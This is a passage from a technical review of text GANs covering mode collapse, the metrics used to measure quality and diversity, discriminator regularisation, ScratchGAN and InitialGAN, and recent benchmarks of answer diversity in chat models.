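where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training raises the rewards of real texts and lowers those of generated ones. The generated texts get weights proportional to $e^{R(x)}/p_{\text{gen}}(x)$, because the method needs samples from $p_\phi$ but has only samples from the generator. The generator then maximises its expected reward plus its entropy, with $\lambda = 1$. Substituting $R(x) = \log p_\phi(x) + \log Z$ gives

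$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[R(x)] + H(p_{\text{gen}}) = -\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_\phi) + \log Z$$

For a fixed reward function, the best generator is therefore $p_\phi$. If the rewards for the three sentences were $\log 0.5$, $\log 0.3$ and $\log 0.2$, the generator would do best by matching the distribution of real text exactly. This is an advantage over using the raw score $D$ as the reward, where the generator does best by collapsing completely.

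Shi and colleagues give another reason why their method should reduce mode collapse. They argue that the Jensen–Shannon divergence of GANs contains the reverse KL from generated to real text, which encourages safe output and discourages anything absent from the training data. Their objective replaces $p_{\text{data}}$ with $p_\phi$, which is never zero.

This argument has several weaknesses. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the generator with a mixture of real and generated text, so it doesn't contain that reverse KL, whereas Shi and colleagues' own objective is a reverse KL. A positive $p_\phi$ keeps the penalty finite when the generator writes a sentence that the training set lacks, which may help it produce new sentences. But it doesn't increase the penalty for leaving sentences out. If $p_\phi$ matched real text in the three-sentence example, the reverse KL for writing only A would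 still be 0.69. The better the reward function fits real text, the closer $p_\phi$ gets to $p_{\text{data}}$.

The entropy bonus is a more convincing explanation, and Shi and colleagues suggest it too. It adds $-\log p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ to the reward, which is an extra 6.9 for a sentence with a probability of 0.1%, but only when the generator samples that sentence. Shi and colleagues did not test a version without the bonus, and their system also differed from SeqGAN by giving word-by-word rewards and training the reward function ten times as much as the generator.

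On COCO captions, they measured how well the generated text covered the word sequences in held-out captions. For sequences of up to four words, their method scored 0.660, compared with 0.551 for likelihood training, 0.513 for SeqGAN and 0.649 for real captions. They also reported 6.91 as the lowest oracle NLL so far on SeqGAN's synthetic data, but Caccia and colleagues reached 5.50 by lowering the temperature of a likelihood-trained model to 0.4.

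### Rewarding novelty

Xu and colleagues changed the discriminator instead. In their tasks an ordinary classifier was almost 99% accurate, so most generated text earned a reward near zero. It also barely separated the most novel texts, with scores such as 0.997 and 0.998. Their system, DP-GAN, uses a language model as the discriminator and rewards each word by how surprising it is:

$$R(y_k) = -\log D(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

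Here $D$ is the probability of the next word, not the probability that a text is real. The discriminator learns to predict generated text well and real text badly. A phrase the generator overuses therefore becomes predictable and gets a low reward, while the reward for surprising words has no upper limit. The generator's final reward for each word is the word's surprise multiplied by the average surprise of its sentence, and computing it requires no rollouts.

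The table gives all counts in thousands.

| Dataset | Measure | Likelihood | SeqGAN | DP-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Words written | 151.2 | 140.5 | 406.8 |
| Yelp | Distinct word pairs | 3.9 | 3.5 | 22.3 |
| Yelp | Distinct sentences | 3.9 | 3.6 | 17.3 |
| Dialogue | Words written | 81.1 | 83.4 | 97.3 |
| Dialogue | Distinct word pairs | 4.4 | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| Dialogue | Distinct sentences | 4.1 | 4.5 | 8.0 |

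DP-GAN's Yelp reviews were almost three times as long as SeqGAN's, which accounts for some of their extra variety. The dialogue results are better evidence that DP-GAN increases variety, because the number of distinct word pairs more than doubled while the text grew by only 17%. Rewarding individual words seems to matter most. On Yelp, word rewards alone produced 14,800 distinct pairs, while sentence rewards alone produced 7,500 in far more text.

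DP-GAN's reward for surprising text can also favor nonsense, because nonsense is surprising too. Xu and colleagues argue that training the discriminator on real text prevents it from rewarding novel but poor writing. However, the discriminator learns to give low rewards only to the kinds of text that the generator has already produced, so a new kind of nonsense could still score well. On all three datasets, human judges ranked DP-GAN's output as the most varied but less fluent than SeqGAN's.

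## How mode collapse is measured

DP-GAN's reviews were more varied than SeqGAN's but less fluent, and whether that counts as progress depends on how one measures variety and quality. Human raters can't settle the question alone, because they usually read one text at a time. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) point out in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* that such raters give good scores to a generator that writes only a few very good sentences. To detect mode collapse, a metric has to be computed over many generated texts together.

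### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU began as a measure of machine translation. It checks how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. For language GANs, the references are usually all the sentences of a held-out set. If $p_k$ is the share of a sentence's $k$-word sequences that occur in the references, then

$$\text{BLEU-}n = B\left(\prod_{k=1}^{n} p_k\right)^{1/n}$$

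where $B$ lowers the score of sentences that are shorter than the references. The generator's score is the average over its sentences.

BLEU penalizes garbled phrases but does not measure variety. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that a collapsed generator can score 100% by repeating one sentence from the corpus. BLEU also penalizes good phrases that don't appear in the reference texts, which could include new ones such as "post Brexit strategy". A likelihood-trained model in Caccia and colleagues' experiments wrote that phrase, although it appears nowhere in its training data.

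Zhu and colleagues introduced Self-BLEU in Texygen to expose repetition. It scores each generated sentence $s$ against all the others in the generated set $S$:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s,\, S \setminus \{s\})$$

Very low values are as suspicious as very high ones, because real captions share many phrases, while captions made of random words would share almost none. A sensible target is therefore the value measured on real text.

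The score also depends on the size of the set, because a sentence has more matches among 10,000 others than among 1,000. The word2vec paper used 1,000 sentences and could not establish how many Zhu and colleagues had used. Comparing Self-BLEU scores from different papers is therefore risky. On captions, Lu and colleagues reported a Self-BLEU of 0.51 for LeakGAN, while Zhu and colleagues reported 0.780, although their scores for SeqGAN, MaliGAN, RankGAN, TextGAN and likelihood training are close.

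Zhu and colleagues also tried scoring sentences with a formal grammar. The scores failed to distinguish the generators and even tended to be better for the more collapsed ones, which may have learned only a few grammatical patterns.

Backward BLEU reverses ordinary BLEU by scoring real held-out sentences against generated ones as references, so the score falls when the generator never writes phrases that people use. Tirotta and Lodi (2021), in *OptAGAN*, report both scores for SNLI, a collection of short everyday sentences. SeqGAN and likelihood training had almost the same ordinary BLEU-2 (0.838 and 0.841), but SeqGAN's backward BLEU-2 was clearly lower (0.768 against 0.843). Nonsense in the generated set barely lowers backward BLEU as long as the real phrases also appear there, so the score needs to be paired with a quality measure.

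The simplest measure of variety is distinct-$n$, the number of different $n$-word sequences divided by the total number. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) uses its complement within a text,

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

which rises when a text gets stuck in a loop. Pooled over many texts, distinct-$n$ also reveals a generator that writes the same text repeatedly. But the share of different sequences falls as the sample grows, because common phrases recur, so the samples should be equally long. Odd word combinations also raise it. One of Semeniuta and colleagues' SeqGAN variants produced 56,200 different four-word sequences, compared with 43,500 for an ordinary language model, yet human raters gave its sentences a slightly lower score.

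### Using a language model as the judge

A separate language model can replace the word counts. The language-model score measures how improbable generated text is under a model trained on real text. Lower is better, but as with BLEU, a generator can get an excellent score by repeating a few very probable sentences. The reverse language-model score measures how improbable real text is under a model trained on generated text. If the generator never produces text about sport, the model trained on its output predicts real sports reports badly.

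In *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018) calculated both scores for several text generators, including two variational autoencoders (VAEs), which turn random codes into sentences.

| Source | Language-model score | Reverse language-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 75.4 | 73.1 |
| Ordinary language model | 88.8 | 78.5 |
| VAE, half of the input words hidden in training | 65.5 | 79.8 |
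| VAE, a quarter of the input words hidden | 59.6 | 112.2 |

Both VAEs wrote text that was more probable than real text, which Cífka and colleagues take as a clear sign of mode collapse. The reverse score supports this for the VAE in the last row. The case against the other VAE is much weaker, since its reverse score is nearly as good as the ordinary language model's. (Readers of the paper should beware of the names. Cífka and colleagues call the reverse score "forward cross entropy" and the ordinary one "reverse cross entropy".)

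A bad reverse score does not prove collapse, because a model trained on garbled text also predicts real text badly. The score also depends on the judge's architecture. Each generator needs a newly trained judge, which took too much computation for Semeniuta and colleagues to use the score while tuning their systems. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues add that both scores may favour generators trained by maximum likelihood, since the judge was trained the same way.

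If the generator gives explicit probabilities for sentences, perplexity can measure its fit to real text without a separate evaluator. Perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log p_{\text{gen}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$ over $N$ tokens of held-out real text. Its logarithm estimates the forward KL divergence up to a constant. Perplexity becomes infinite if the generator assigns zero probability to any of those tokens.

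Perplexity penalizes a generator for missing real text but does little to penalize nonsense. Suppose a generator writes nonsense 99% of the time and otherwise draws from a good model. It still gives each real sentence at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model does, which adds at most $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the sentence's negative log-likelihood. Over 20 words, this raises perplexity by at most 26%, for example from 42 to 53. Perplexity can also disagree with other metrics. On news sentences, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues measured a perplexity of 154 for ScratchGAN and 42 for likelihood training, even though ScratchGAN did slightly better on the Fréchet distance.

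### Comparing sentence embeddings

The Fréchet distance compares meanings instead of exact words. An embedding model converts each sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The metric treats the real and the generated vectors as two Gaussian clouds, with means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$, and computes

$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

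Cífka and colleagues adapted this metric from image generation. Its first term grows as the average sentence vectors of real and generated text move apart, and its second grows as the spreads of those vectors differ more. If a generator wrote only one sentence and its vector equalled the real average, the first term would be zero, but the second would equal the total variance of the real sentence vectors.

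Even a perfect generator would score above zero on a finite sample. Cífka and colleagues measured 0.42 between real training sentences and real test sentences, compared with 0.63 for their language model. They used 10,000 sentences from each source, which is probably too few to estimate a covariance matrix accurately in 4,096 dimensions.

The distance also depends on sentence length. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues selected only very short or very long real sentences, the distance to other real text rose slightly. Tirotta and Lodi argue that this effect can hide worse problems. On SNLI, the distance was 0.54 for ScratchGAN and 1.77 for their own system, OptAGAN, although a two-dimensional plot suggested that ScratchGAN's sentences missed most of the real distribution. But the plot showed only 10–15% of the variation in the embeddings, and the two systems had identical backward BLEU-4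 scores.

*MAUVE* (2021) avoids the Gaussian assumption by grouping the embeddings of real and generated texts into clusters and counting how many texts from each source fall into each cluster. It then measures the KL divergence from each source to mixtures of the two in many proportions, and summarises the resulting curve as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. A generator that drops a subject leaves a cluster with almost no generated texts, which lowers the score. But a hundred copies of one text count the same as a hundred different texts in the same cluster, so this kind of repetition may not lower the score.

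### Testing the metrics on damaged text

Semeniuta and colleagues tested the metrics by altering real text in known ways. They imitated mode collapse by removing whole topics, such as fiction, from a labelled dataset, and poor writing by deleting words or swapping their positions.

| Damage | BLEU-4 | Fréchet distance | Reverse language-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics removed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
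| Words deleted | Weak reaction | Detected | Detected |
| Words swapped | Detected | Weak reaction | Detected |

Self-BLEU did not detect the removed topics either, probably because the remaining sentences still differed in wording. This collapse was mild, since all the remaining sentences were human-written and few were repeats. Self-BLEU does rise when a generator keeps repeating itself. TextGAN, for example, scored 0.96 on news sentences.

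*Mark-Evaluate* (Mordido and Meinel, 2020) repeated two of these tests with BERT embeddings. The Fréchet distance again rose as topics disappeared, and this time it also detected swapped words, so its earlier weakness came from the older embedding models.

They also tested metrics that report precision and recall separately. One of these draws a sphere around every real embedding, reaching to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and does the same for the generated embeddings. Precision is the share of generated sentences that fall inside a real sphere, and recall is the share of real sentences that fall inside a generated one. Removing topics should lower only recall, and it roughly did. Swapping words should lower only precision, but recall fell as well, so low recall alone can mean bad writing instead of mode collapse. Mordido and Meinel's own metric, which is based on a method ecologists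 use to estimate animal populations, distinguished the two in both tests.

In a harder test, BLEU scored incoherent text almost as high as real text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a 5-gram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous four, on news sentences. Its BLEU-5 was 20.67, compared with 20.73 for real training text. Its Self-BLEU-5, where a lower score means more variety, was 19.73, compared with 20.73. One of the model's sentences begins "The bridge opens fire Dallas". A 5-gram model gets most five-word stretches right but doesn't connect them coherently, and BLEU-5 doesn't measure anything longer than five words.

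Caccia and colleagues found much the same with a neural model. At the temperature where its BLEU score matched that of real text, its sentences had little coherent meaning. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature until its BLEU-5 score was twice that of real text.

None of the metrics Semeniuta and colleagues tested can detect copying. A model that memorised the training set and output its sentences at random would score perfectly on all of them. Perplexity on held-out text would detect this, because such a model gives new sentences zero probability. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues checked for copying by finding the longest word sequences that generated sentences shared with the training set.

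### The flaw in the oracle test

SeqGAN's synthetic test ignores variety, as the language-model score does. Caccia and colleagues exploited this by sampling from a likelihood-trained model at lower temperatures.

| Source | Oracle NLL (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

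With its parameters unchanged, the model went from last place to well ahead of both GANs. At temperature 0.001, it repeats a single sequence and gets the best score. The oracle's own sequences, which are the real data in this test, scored 5.75 in Guo and colleagues' results. A generator that scores lower than that is producing text that is too predictable, so scores below 5.75 should not have counted as improvements.

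The improvements published for SeqGAN and LeakGAN on this test could reflect better modelling or just lower entropy, meaning more predictable text, and the test can't distinguish the two. Caccia and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the negative log-likelihood of held-out oracle sequences under the generator, which rises sharply when the generator loses variety.

### The temperature sweep

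With two numbers per system, comparisons often end in a draw, because one generator writes better sentences and another more varied ones. Any generator that picks words from a probability distribution can trade one for the other at no cost, simply by changing its temperature. Caccia and colleagues proposed to compare generators over a whole range of temperatures:

1. Choose a temperature $\alpha$ and divide the network's raw word scores by it before the softmax. At $\alpha = 0.5$, word probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.
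2. Generate a set of sentences and measure quality and diversity, for example with BLEU-5 and Self-BLEU-5. The two numbers give one point on a chart.
3. Repeat this at other temperatures until the points form a curve.
4. Draw the curve for each generator. If one curve is better everywhere, that generator offers higher quality at any level of diversity. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much diversity the user wants.

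Caccia and colleagues never raised the likelihood-trained model's temperature above 1, because forward KL does not make a model underestimate the variety of real text. For the language-model scores on news, they stopped lowering the temperature once the judge model trained on the generated text did no better than a table of word frequencies. The likelihood-trained model reached that point at a temperature below 0.5, by which time it had collapsed severely.

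The 300 GAN configurations tried on each dataset were all versions of one program based on SeqGAN. Besides the entropy bonus, its options included LeakGAN's shared features, rewards for individual words, a learned baseline and alternating likelihood updates. The likelihood-trained model used the same program with adversarial training switched off, and it got one-sixth as many trials. The extra trials should have favoured the GAN, although it also had many more settings to tune.

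Likelihood training performed best across the whole quality–diversity range, on both the synthetic data and news sentences. Only cooperative training, which has a similar objective, matched it, and only on the synthetic data. The news results below show likelihood training ahead on both quality and diversity.

| Source | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
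| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood-trained model has a higher BLEU score than LeakGAN and repeats itself less. SeqGAN repeats itself even less but has a much lower BLEU score, so this table isn't enough to rank the two. In the temperature sweep, the likelihood-trained model ranks above SeqGAN because it becomes more varied at a higher temperature while its BLEU score stays above SeqGAN's.

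The comparison is limited on news because the figures for SeqGAN, LeakGAN, RankGAN and MaliGAN are single points from Lu and colleagues' paper. Among the systems trained by policy gradient, only Caccia and colleagues' own GAN has a full curve there. Adjusting temperature word by word is another limitation, because it is not the same as adjusting it for whole sentences and makes the beginnings of sentences too uniform. Discarding sentences to which the generator assigns a low probability gave a slightly better trade-off, but this method becomes exponentially slower as the probability threshold rises.

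The curves are also only as reliable as the metrics used to draw them. BLEU has the faults described above, and the language-model scores may favour likelihood training. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues ran a sweep with the Fréchet distance, ScratchGAN scored slightly better than likelihood training, but the language-model scores still favoured the likelihood-trained model. The finding that likelihood training always wins therefore holds for the GANs and metrics that Caccia and colleagues tested, but is less certain for others.

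Semeniuta and colleagues had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion without a sweep. They gave each system 100 search trials and then retrained the best configuration seven times, because GAN results varied a lot with the random starting point. None of the eight GANs was convincingly better than the language model. The closest rival was a simple version of SeqGAN:

| Measure | Language model | Simple SeqGAN |
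|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (higher is better) | 0.204 | 0.225 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 3.49 |
| Language-model score (lower is better) | 28.7 | 27.1 |
| Reverse language-model score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 |

The GAN scores better on every measure of quality, though the gap in human ratings is within the variation between runs. It scores worse on both measures that also respond to diversity, as one would expect if adversarial training had narrowed its output. On BLEU alone, the GAN would have looked like the better model. When Semeniuta and colleagues tuned the GANs for the Fréchet distance, the search selected the lowest learning rates for the generator, which meant almost no adversarial training.

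### Diversity in current language models

Language GANs imitated one fixed collection of sentences, whereas a chat model answers prompts, so measuring its mode collapse means measuring how much its answers to the same prompt differ. Word overlap is a poor measure of this, because two answers can share few words and still recommend the same film.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts the different ideas in a model's answers. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that invite different answers, such as requests for a riddle or the name of an African capital. A model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1. A classifier then puts two answers in the same group if someone who has read one would gain little from reading the other. $\text{distinct}_k$ is the number of groups among $k$ answers.

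A second measure adds quality. It imagines a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8, and it gives credit only to answers that start a new group:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{w_1 n_1 u_1 + \dots + w_k n_k u_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}, \qquad w_i = 0.8^{\,i-1}$$

Here $u_i$ is a reward model's score for the quality of answer $i$, from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is the chance that the user reaches answer $i$. Ten different answers of quality 8 give a utility of 8, while ten equivalent ones give 1.8.

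| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest Llama model gave more than twice as many distinct answers as GPT-4o but scored lower on utility, so much of its variety was of little use. The researchers also wrote eight answers to each prompt, which were more diverse than those of most models. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the scores may not hold for newer ones.

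The classifier matched human labels on only 79% of test pairs, and its errors matter most for low scores. If it randomly separated a fifth of equivalent pairs, a model that gave ten equivalent answers would score about 2 instead of 1. Its real errors are probably not random, and it should label exact copies as equivalent, but the difference between scores of 1.8 and 2.3 may still mean little.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, extends the measurement to similarity between different models' answers. In one example, 25 models each responded 50 times to "Write a metaphor involving time". The researchers plotted embeddings of the responses in two dimensions and reported just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They also measured the cosine similarity between answers and treated values above thresholds such as 0.8 as a sign of convergence.

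Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study lacks a proper baseline. It compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, whose median similarity is about 0.11. But answers to the same prompt share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of same-prompt answers with different ideas and found that 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Judging whether that convergence is unusual would require human answers to the same prompts.

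Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the metaphors without embeddings. They used a language model to label what each of 750 new responses from 15 models compared time to, and the river appeared in 80.5% of them. They then calculated the effective number of ideas, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the shares. Three equally common ideas give 3, while a 90–10 split between two ideas gives 1.4. The effective number was 6.2 for all responses, but only 1.9 for the 617 that offered a single metaphor, because some models had listed several. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, from 43 models, the river reached 90.2% and weaving only 3.3%. The responses are thus highly concentrated around one image instead of two. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is a poor example of how models behave in general.

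These studies use several older metrics in new forms. $\text{Distinct}_k$ is distinct-$n$ with groups of equivalent answers in place of word sequences, and cosine similarity relies on sentence embeddings, as the Fréchet distance does. Self-BLEU is still used as a quick check for repeated wording, for instance in the 2024 RAID benchmark. BLEU is less useful for judging whether two answers offer the same idea. Zhang and colleagues tested it and two related metrics for this purpose, and all three diverged from human judgement. Backward BLEU, the reverse language-model score, the Fréchet distance and MAUVE could still show what a model leaves out, but they need a large set of human answers for comparison. NoveltyBench has only eight human answers for each of 100 prompts, and the Hivemind study collected none.

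## Keeping the discriminator from becoming too strong

The GANs that did best in these comparisons had changed little since their likelihood pretraining. To learn more from adversarial training, a generator needs discriminator scores that stay useful over thousands of updates. It learns a weak discriminator's mistakes in ranking sentences, but it learns next to nothing from one so strong that almost every generated sentence gets the same score. The notes to *SeqGAN PyTorch*, a public reimplementation of SeqGAN, recommend avoiding both extremes and say that the adversarial phase sometimes makes the NLL worse.

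Lu and colleagues found it odd that a better-trained discriminator could give worse rewards, since it should estimate the real distribution more accurately. But their example of two discriminators with identical rankings shows that an accurate discriminator can still give well-spread scores.

### SeqGAN's update schedules

The simplest control is how often each network trains. In experiments on their synthetic data, Yu and colleagues varied how much the generator trained per round, how many fresh sets of generated sequences the discriminator trained on, and how many passes it made over each set.

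| Schedule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Much more generator than discriminator training | Fast convergence, then instability |
| More discriminator passes over each set | Less instability |
| Only one epoch of generator training before the discriminator trains again | Stable learning |
| Several fresh sets of generated sequences per round | Better overall performance, with good stability |

Under the first schedule, the generator improved faster than the discriminator, whose scores gradually became misleading. The last schedule trained the discriminator on the same real sequences alongside many different generated ones, which Yu and colleagues credit for the discriminator's more comprehensive guidance.

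More discriminator training worked better in all four results, but the generators had already converged under likelihood training. When the same team cut pretraining short, the discriminator rejected almost everything with high confidence. The right schedule therefore depends on how good the generator already is. The oracle NLL also doesn't measure variety, so it could have missed a schedule that caused mode collapse.

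### How each control changes the score

Giving the discriminator fewer updates leaves it less trained and less confident. Its scores are less extreme, but they also contain more errors and lag behind the generator's current output.

**A smaller discriminator** gives the same score to sentences that differ only in ways it cannot represent. One that averages word vectors, for example, can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

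**Weight decay** penalises large weights. Without it, a discriminator that already separates its training sentences can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights. Suppose two generated sentences have logits of −1 and −2, which give rewards of 0.27 and 0.12. Multiplying the logits by five reduces the rewards to 0.007 and 0.00005. The ranking is the same, but the gap between the rewards has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.007.

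**Dropout** sets randomly chosen values inside the discriminator to zero during training. The discriminator then can't depend on any single feature, such as one telltale word, and has to use several. This makes a sentence with one fault more likely to keep part of its score.

**Layer normalisation** rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread for every input, so no sentence can get an extreme score merely by producing very large values there. **Spectral normalisation** divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This limits how much the score can change when one word replaces another, so a sentence that is one word away from a real one must score fairly close to it. (It is one way to impose a Lipschitz constraint, which is central to Wasserstein critics.)

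**Label smoothing** replaces the training targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones, such as 0.9 and 0.1. The best score for a sentence is then the average target,

$$\frac{0.9\,p_{\text{data}}(x) + 0.1\,p_{\text{gen}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)} = 0.1 + 0.8\,D^*(x)$$

This raises low scores but doesn't spread them out. The earlier batch, with scores from 0.0005 to 0.004, would score from 0.1004 to 0.1032, a slightly narrower range. With log-odds as the reward, the gap between the highest and lowest rewards would shrink from 2.08 to 0.03. Label smoothing can discourage the runaway confidence described under weight decay, but it can't restore score differences that an ideal discriminator would not produce.

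**Input noise** corrupts real and generated text in the same way, which can reduce the total variation distance between them but never increase it. If noise replaces each word with a random one 10% of the time, it leaves 90% of single words unchanged, but only 59% of five-word phrases and 12% of 20-word sentences. It therefore hides incoherence more than it hides unusual word frequencies, and could push the discriminator towards shallower cues.

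**Replay** adds sentences from older versions of the generator to the discriminator's training data. In the earlier three-sentence example, a generator that had switched from writing only A to writing only B could score 1 by switching back. If half of the generated examples come from the older version, the ideal scores become 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 1 for C, so the generator gains much less by returning to A and gains the most by writing C, which neither version wrote.

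### ScratchGAN

ScratchGAN is the best-documented language GAN that works without likelihood pretraining. Its generator begins by writing random words, and a discriminator that judged only whole sentences would reject them all. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues therefore used a recurrent discriminator, an LSTM that estimates after every word whether the text so far is real. The reward for word $t$ is

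$$r_t = 2D(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) - 1$$

which lies between −1 and 1. The policy gradient weights each word by its own reward plus later ones, $R_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t} r_s$, minus a baseline. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the influence of later rewards.

Word-by-word scores give even a random generator something to learn from. Suppose 5% of real sentences begin with "The". A generator that picks uniformly from 5,700 words begins with "The" only 0.018% of the time, so an ideal discriminator would give that opening a score of 0.997 and a reward of 0.99. A word that opens one real sentence in 100,000 would score 0.05 and receive a reward of −0.89. The advantage comes from judging short openings, which are harder to classify with near-certainty than whole sentences. The reward formula does not enlarge small differences, since scores of 0.001 and 0.004 become rewards of −0.998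 and −0.992.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues cite Semeniuta and colleagues for the claim that rewarding each word works better than scoring whole sentences, but the cited evidence is mixed. With pretrained generators, rewarding each word gave a better reverse language-model score than rollouts (80.7 against 106.6) and better human ratings (3.27 against 2.78), but a slightly worse Fréchet distance (0.364 against 0.348).

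The rest of the recipe is as follows:

- **Large batches.** Each update averages over hundreds of sentences. The noise in a policy gradient falls with the square root of the batch size, so 512 sentences give about 2.8 times less noise than 64.
- **Discriminator regularisation.** The discriminator uses layer normalisation, dropout and weight decay, mainly to stop it from memorising the training text.
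- **Position information.** Early generators avoided both short and long sentences, although an LSTM discriminator should in theory have noticed. Adding eight sine waves of different periods to its input, as a marker of each word's position, brought the lengths much closer to those of real text. A slight bias towards shorter sentences remained.
- **Pretrained word vectors.** Both networks use fixed GloVe vectors, which other researchers had learned from a large text collection. ScratchGAN therefore avoids likelihood pretraining but not pretraining of every kind.

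The networks take turns, with one discriminator update for each generator update. These settings worked best on EMNLP news and on WikiText-103, a set of almost four million Wikipedia sentences:

| Setting | EMNLP news | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator learning rate | 0.000096 | 0.000167 |
| Discriminator learning rate | 0.0094 | 0.0030 |
| Batch size | 512 | 768 |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.23 | 0.79 |
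| Dropout on the discriminator's word vectors | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On news data, the discriminator's learning rate was about 98 times the generator's, which does not suggest that the discriminator was being held back. The gap did not need to be that large, since runs with nearly equal rates also fell within the range that gave good results.

In their ablation, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues started with a version of SeqGAN that had word-by-word rewards but no pretraining, then added one ingredient at a time. The Fréchet distance on news fell from 0.084 to 0.015. These distances are not comparable with those of Semeniuta and colleagues, who used a different embedding model. Larger batches reduced the distance most, and discriminator regularisation also helped substantially. They added pretrained vectors and the baseline later. An ingredient's apparent contribution can depend on the order, so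 the ablation doesn't prove that batch size would matter most in every setup.

Training was unusually stable for a language GAN. Fifty runs with different random seeds gave a distance of 0.018 ± 0.0008, and none diverged or collapsed. Varying the settings within a broad range gave 0.021 ± 0.0056.

The comparison with likelihood training is less clear-cut. ScratchGAN had a slightly better Fréchet distance on both datasets, but its perplexity on news was 154, against 42 for likelihood training, so it gave the next word of a real sentence about 3.7 times less probability on average. Random output scored 5,725. Perplexity favours a model trained to minimise it, but the Fréchet comparison favours ScratchGAN, because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues chose the ScratchGAN checkpoint with the best Fréchet distance and the likelihood-trained model with the best perplexity.

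Nearly equal scores on this distance can also hide poor sentences. In *InitialGAN*, Ren and Li (2022) replaced 10% of the words in a set of sentences with random ones, and the distance hardly changed. One ScratchGAN sample begins "We are pleased for the trust and it was incredible". ScratchGAN's samples also shared fewer sequences of five or more words with the training text than real held-out sentences did. This smaller overlap rules out wholesale copying, but it is also consistent with the weaker local fluency that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues acknowledge.

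### InitialGAN

Ren and Li removed ScratchGAN's pretrained vectors and found that it no longer outperformed likelihood training on news. Their system, InitialGAN, starts with all its parameters random, but one component, the aligner, trains before the others. It learns to represent words as vectors by filling in hidden words in the training sentences. The generator then produces a vector for each position, and a fixed layer from the aligner converts it into a word. The discriminator takes the vectors as input, so its gradient can reach the generator without REINFORCE.

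Such a generator does not draw words from a probability distribution, so it needs another source of variety. Earlier recurrent generators tended to ignore random noise in their input. InitialGAN instead applies 75% dropout to the generator's input during both training and generation. Without dropout, Self-BLEU on captions rose from 0.391 to 0.719, a clear sign of mode collapse. This dropout adds randomness to the generator and is not a way of weakening the discriminator.

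The other change counters vanishing gradients inside the networks. An LSTM multiplies its output by a gate between 0 and 1, which shrinks the gradient at every layer. Ren and Li added layer normalisation after the gate. The normalisation's derivative is roughly $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values it rescales. Since $\sigma$ is below 1 here, the gradient grows again.

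The table gives their scores for sequences of up to five words.

| Source | Captions: Self-BLEU | Captions: backward BLEU | News: Self-BLEU | News: backward BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 0.348 | 0.354 | 0.205 | 0.206 |
| Likelihood training | 0.372 | 0.320 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| SeqGAN | 0.699 | 0.223 | 0.279 | 0.099 |
| ScratchGAN | 0.357 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 0.172 |
| InitialGAN | 0.391 | 0.331 | 0.237 | 0.177 |

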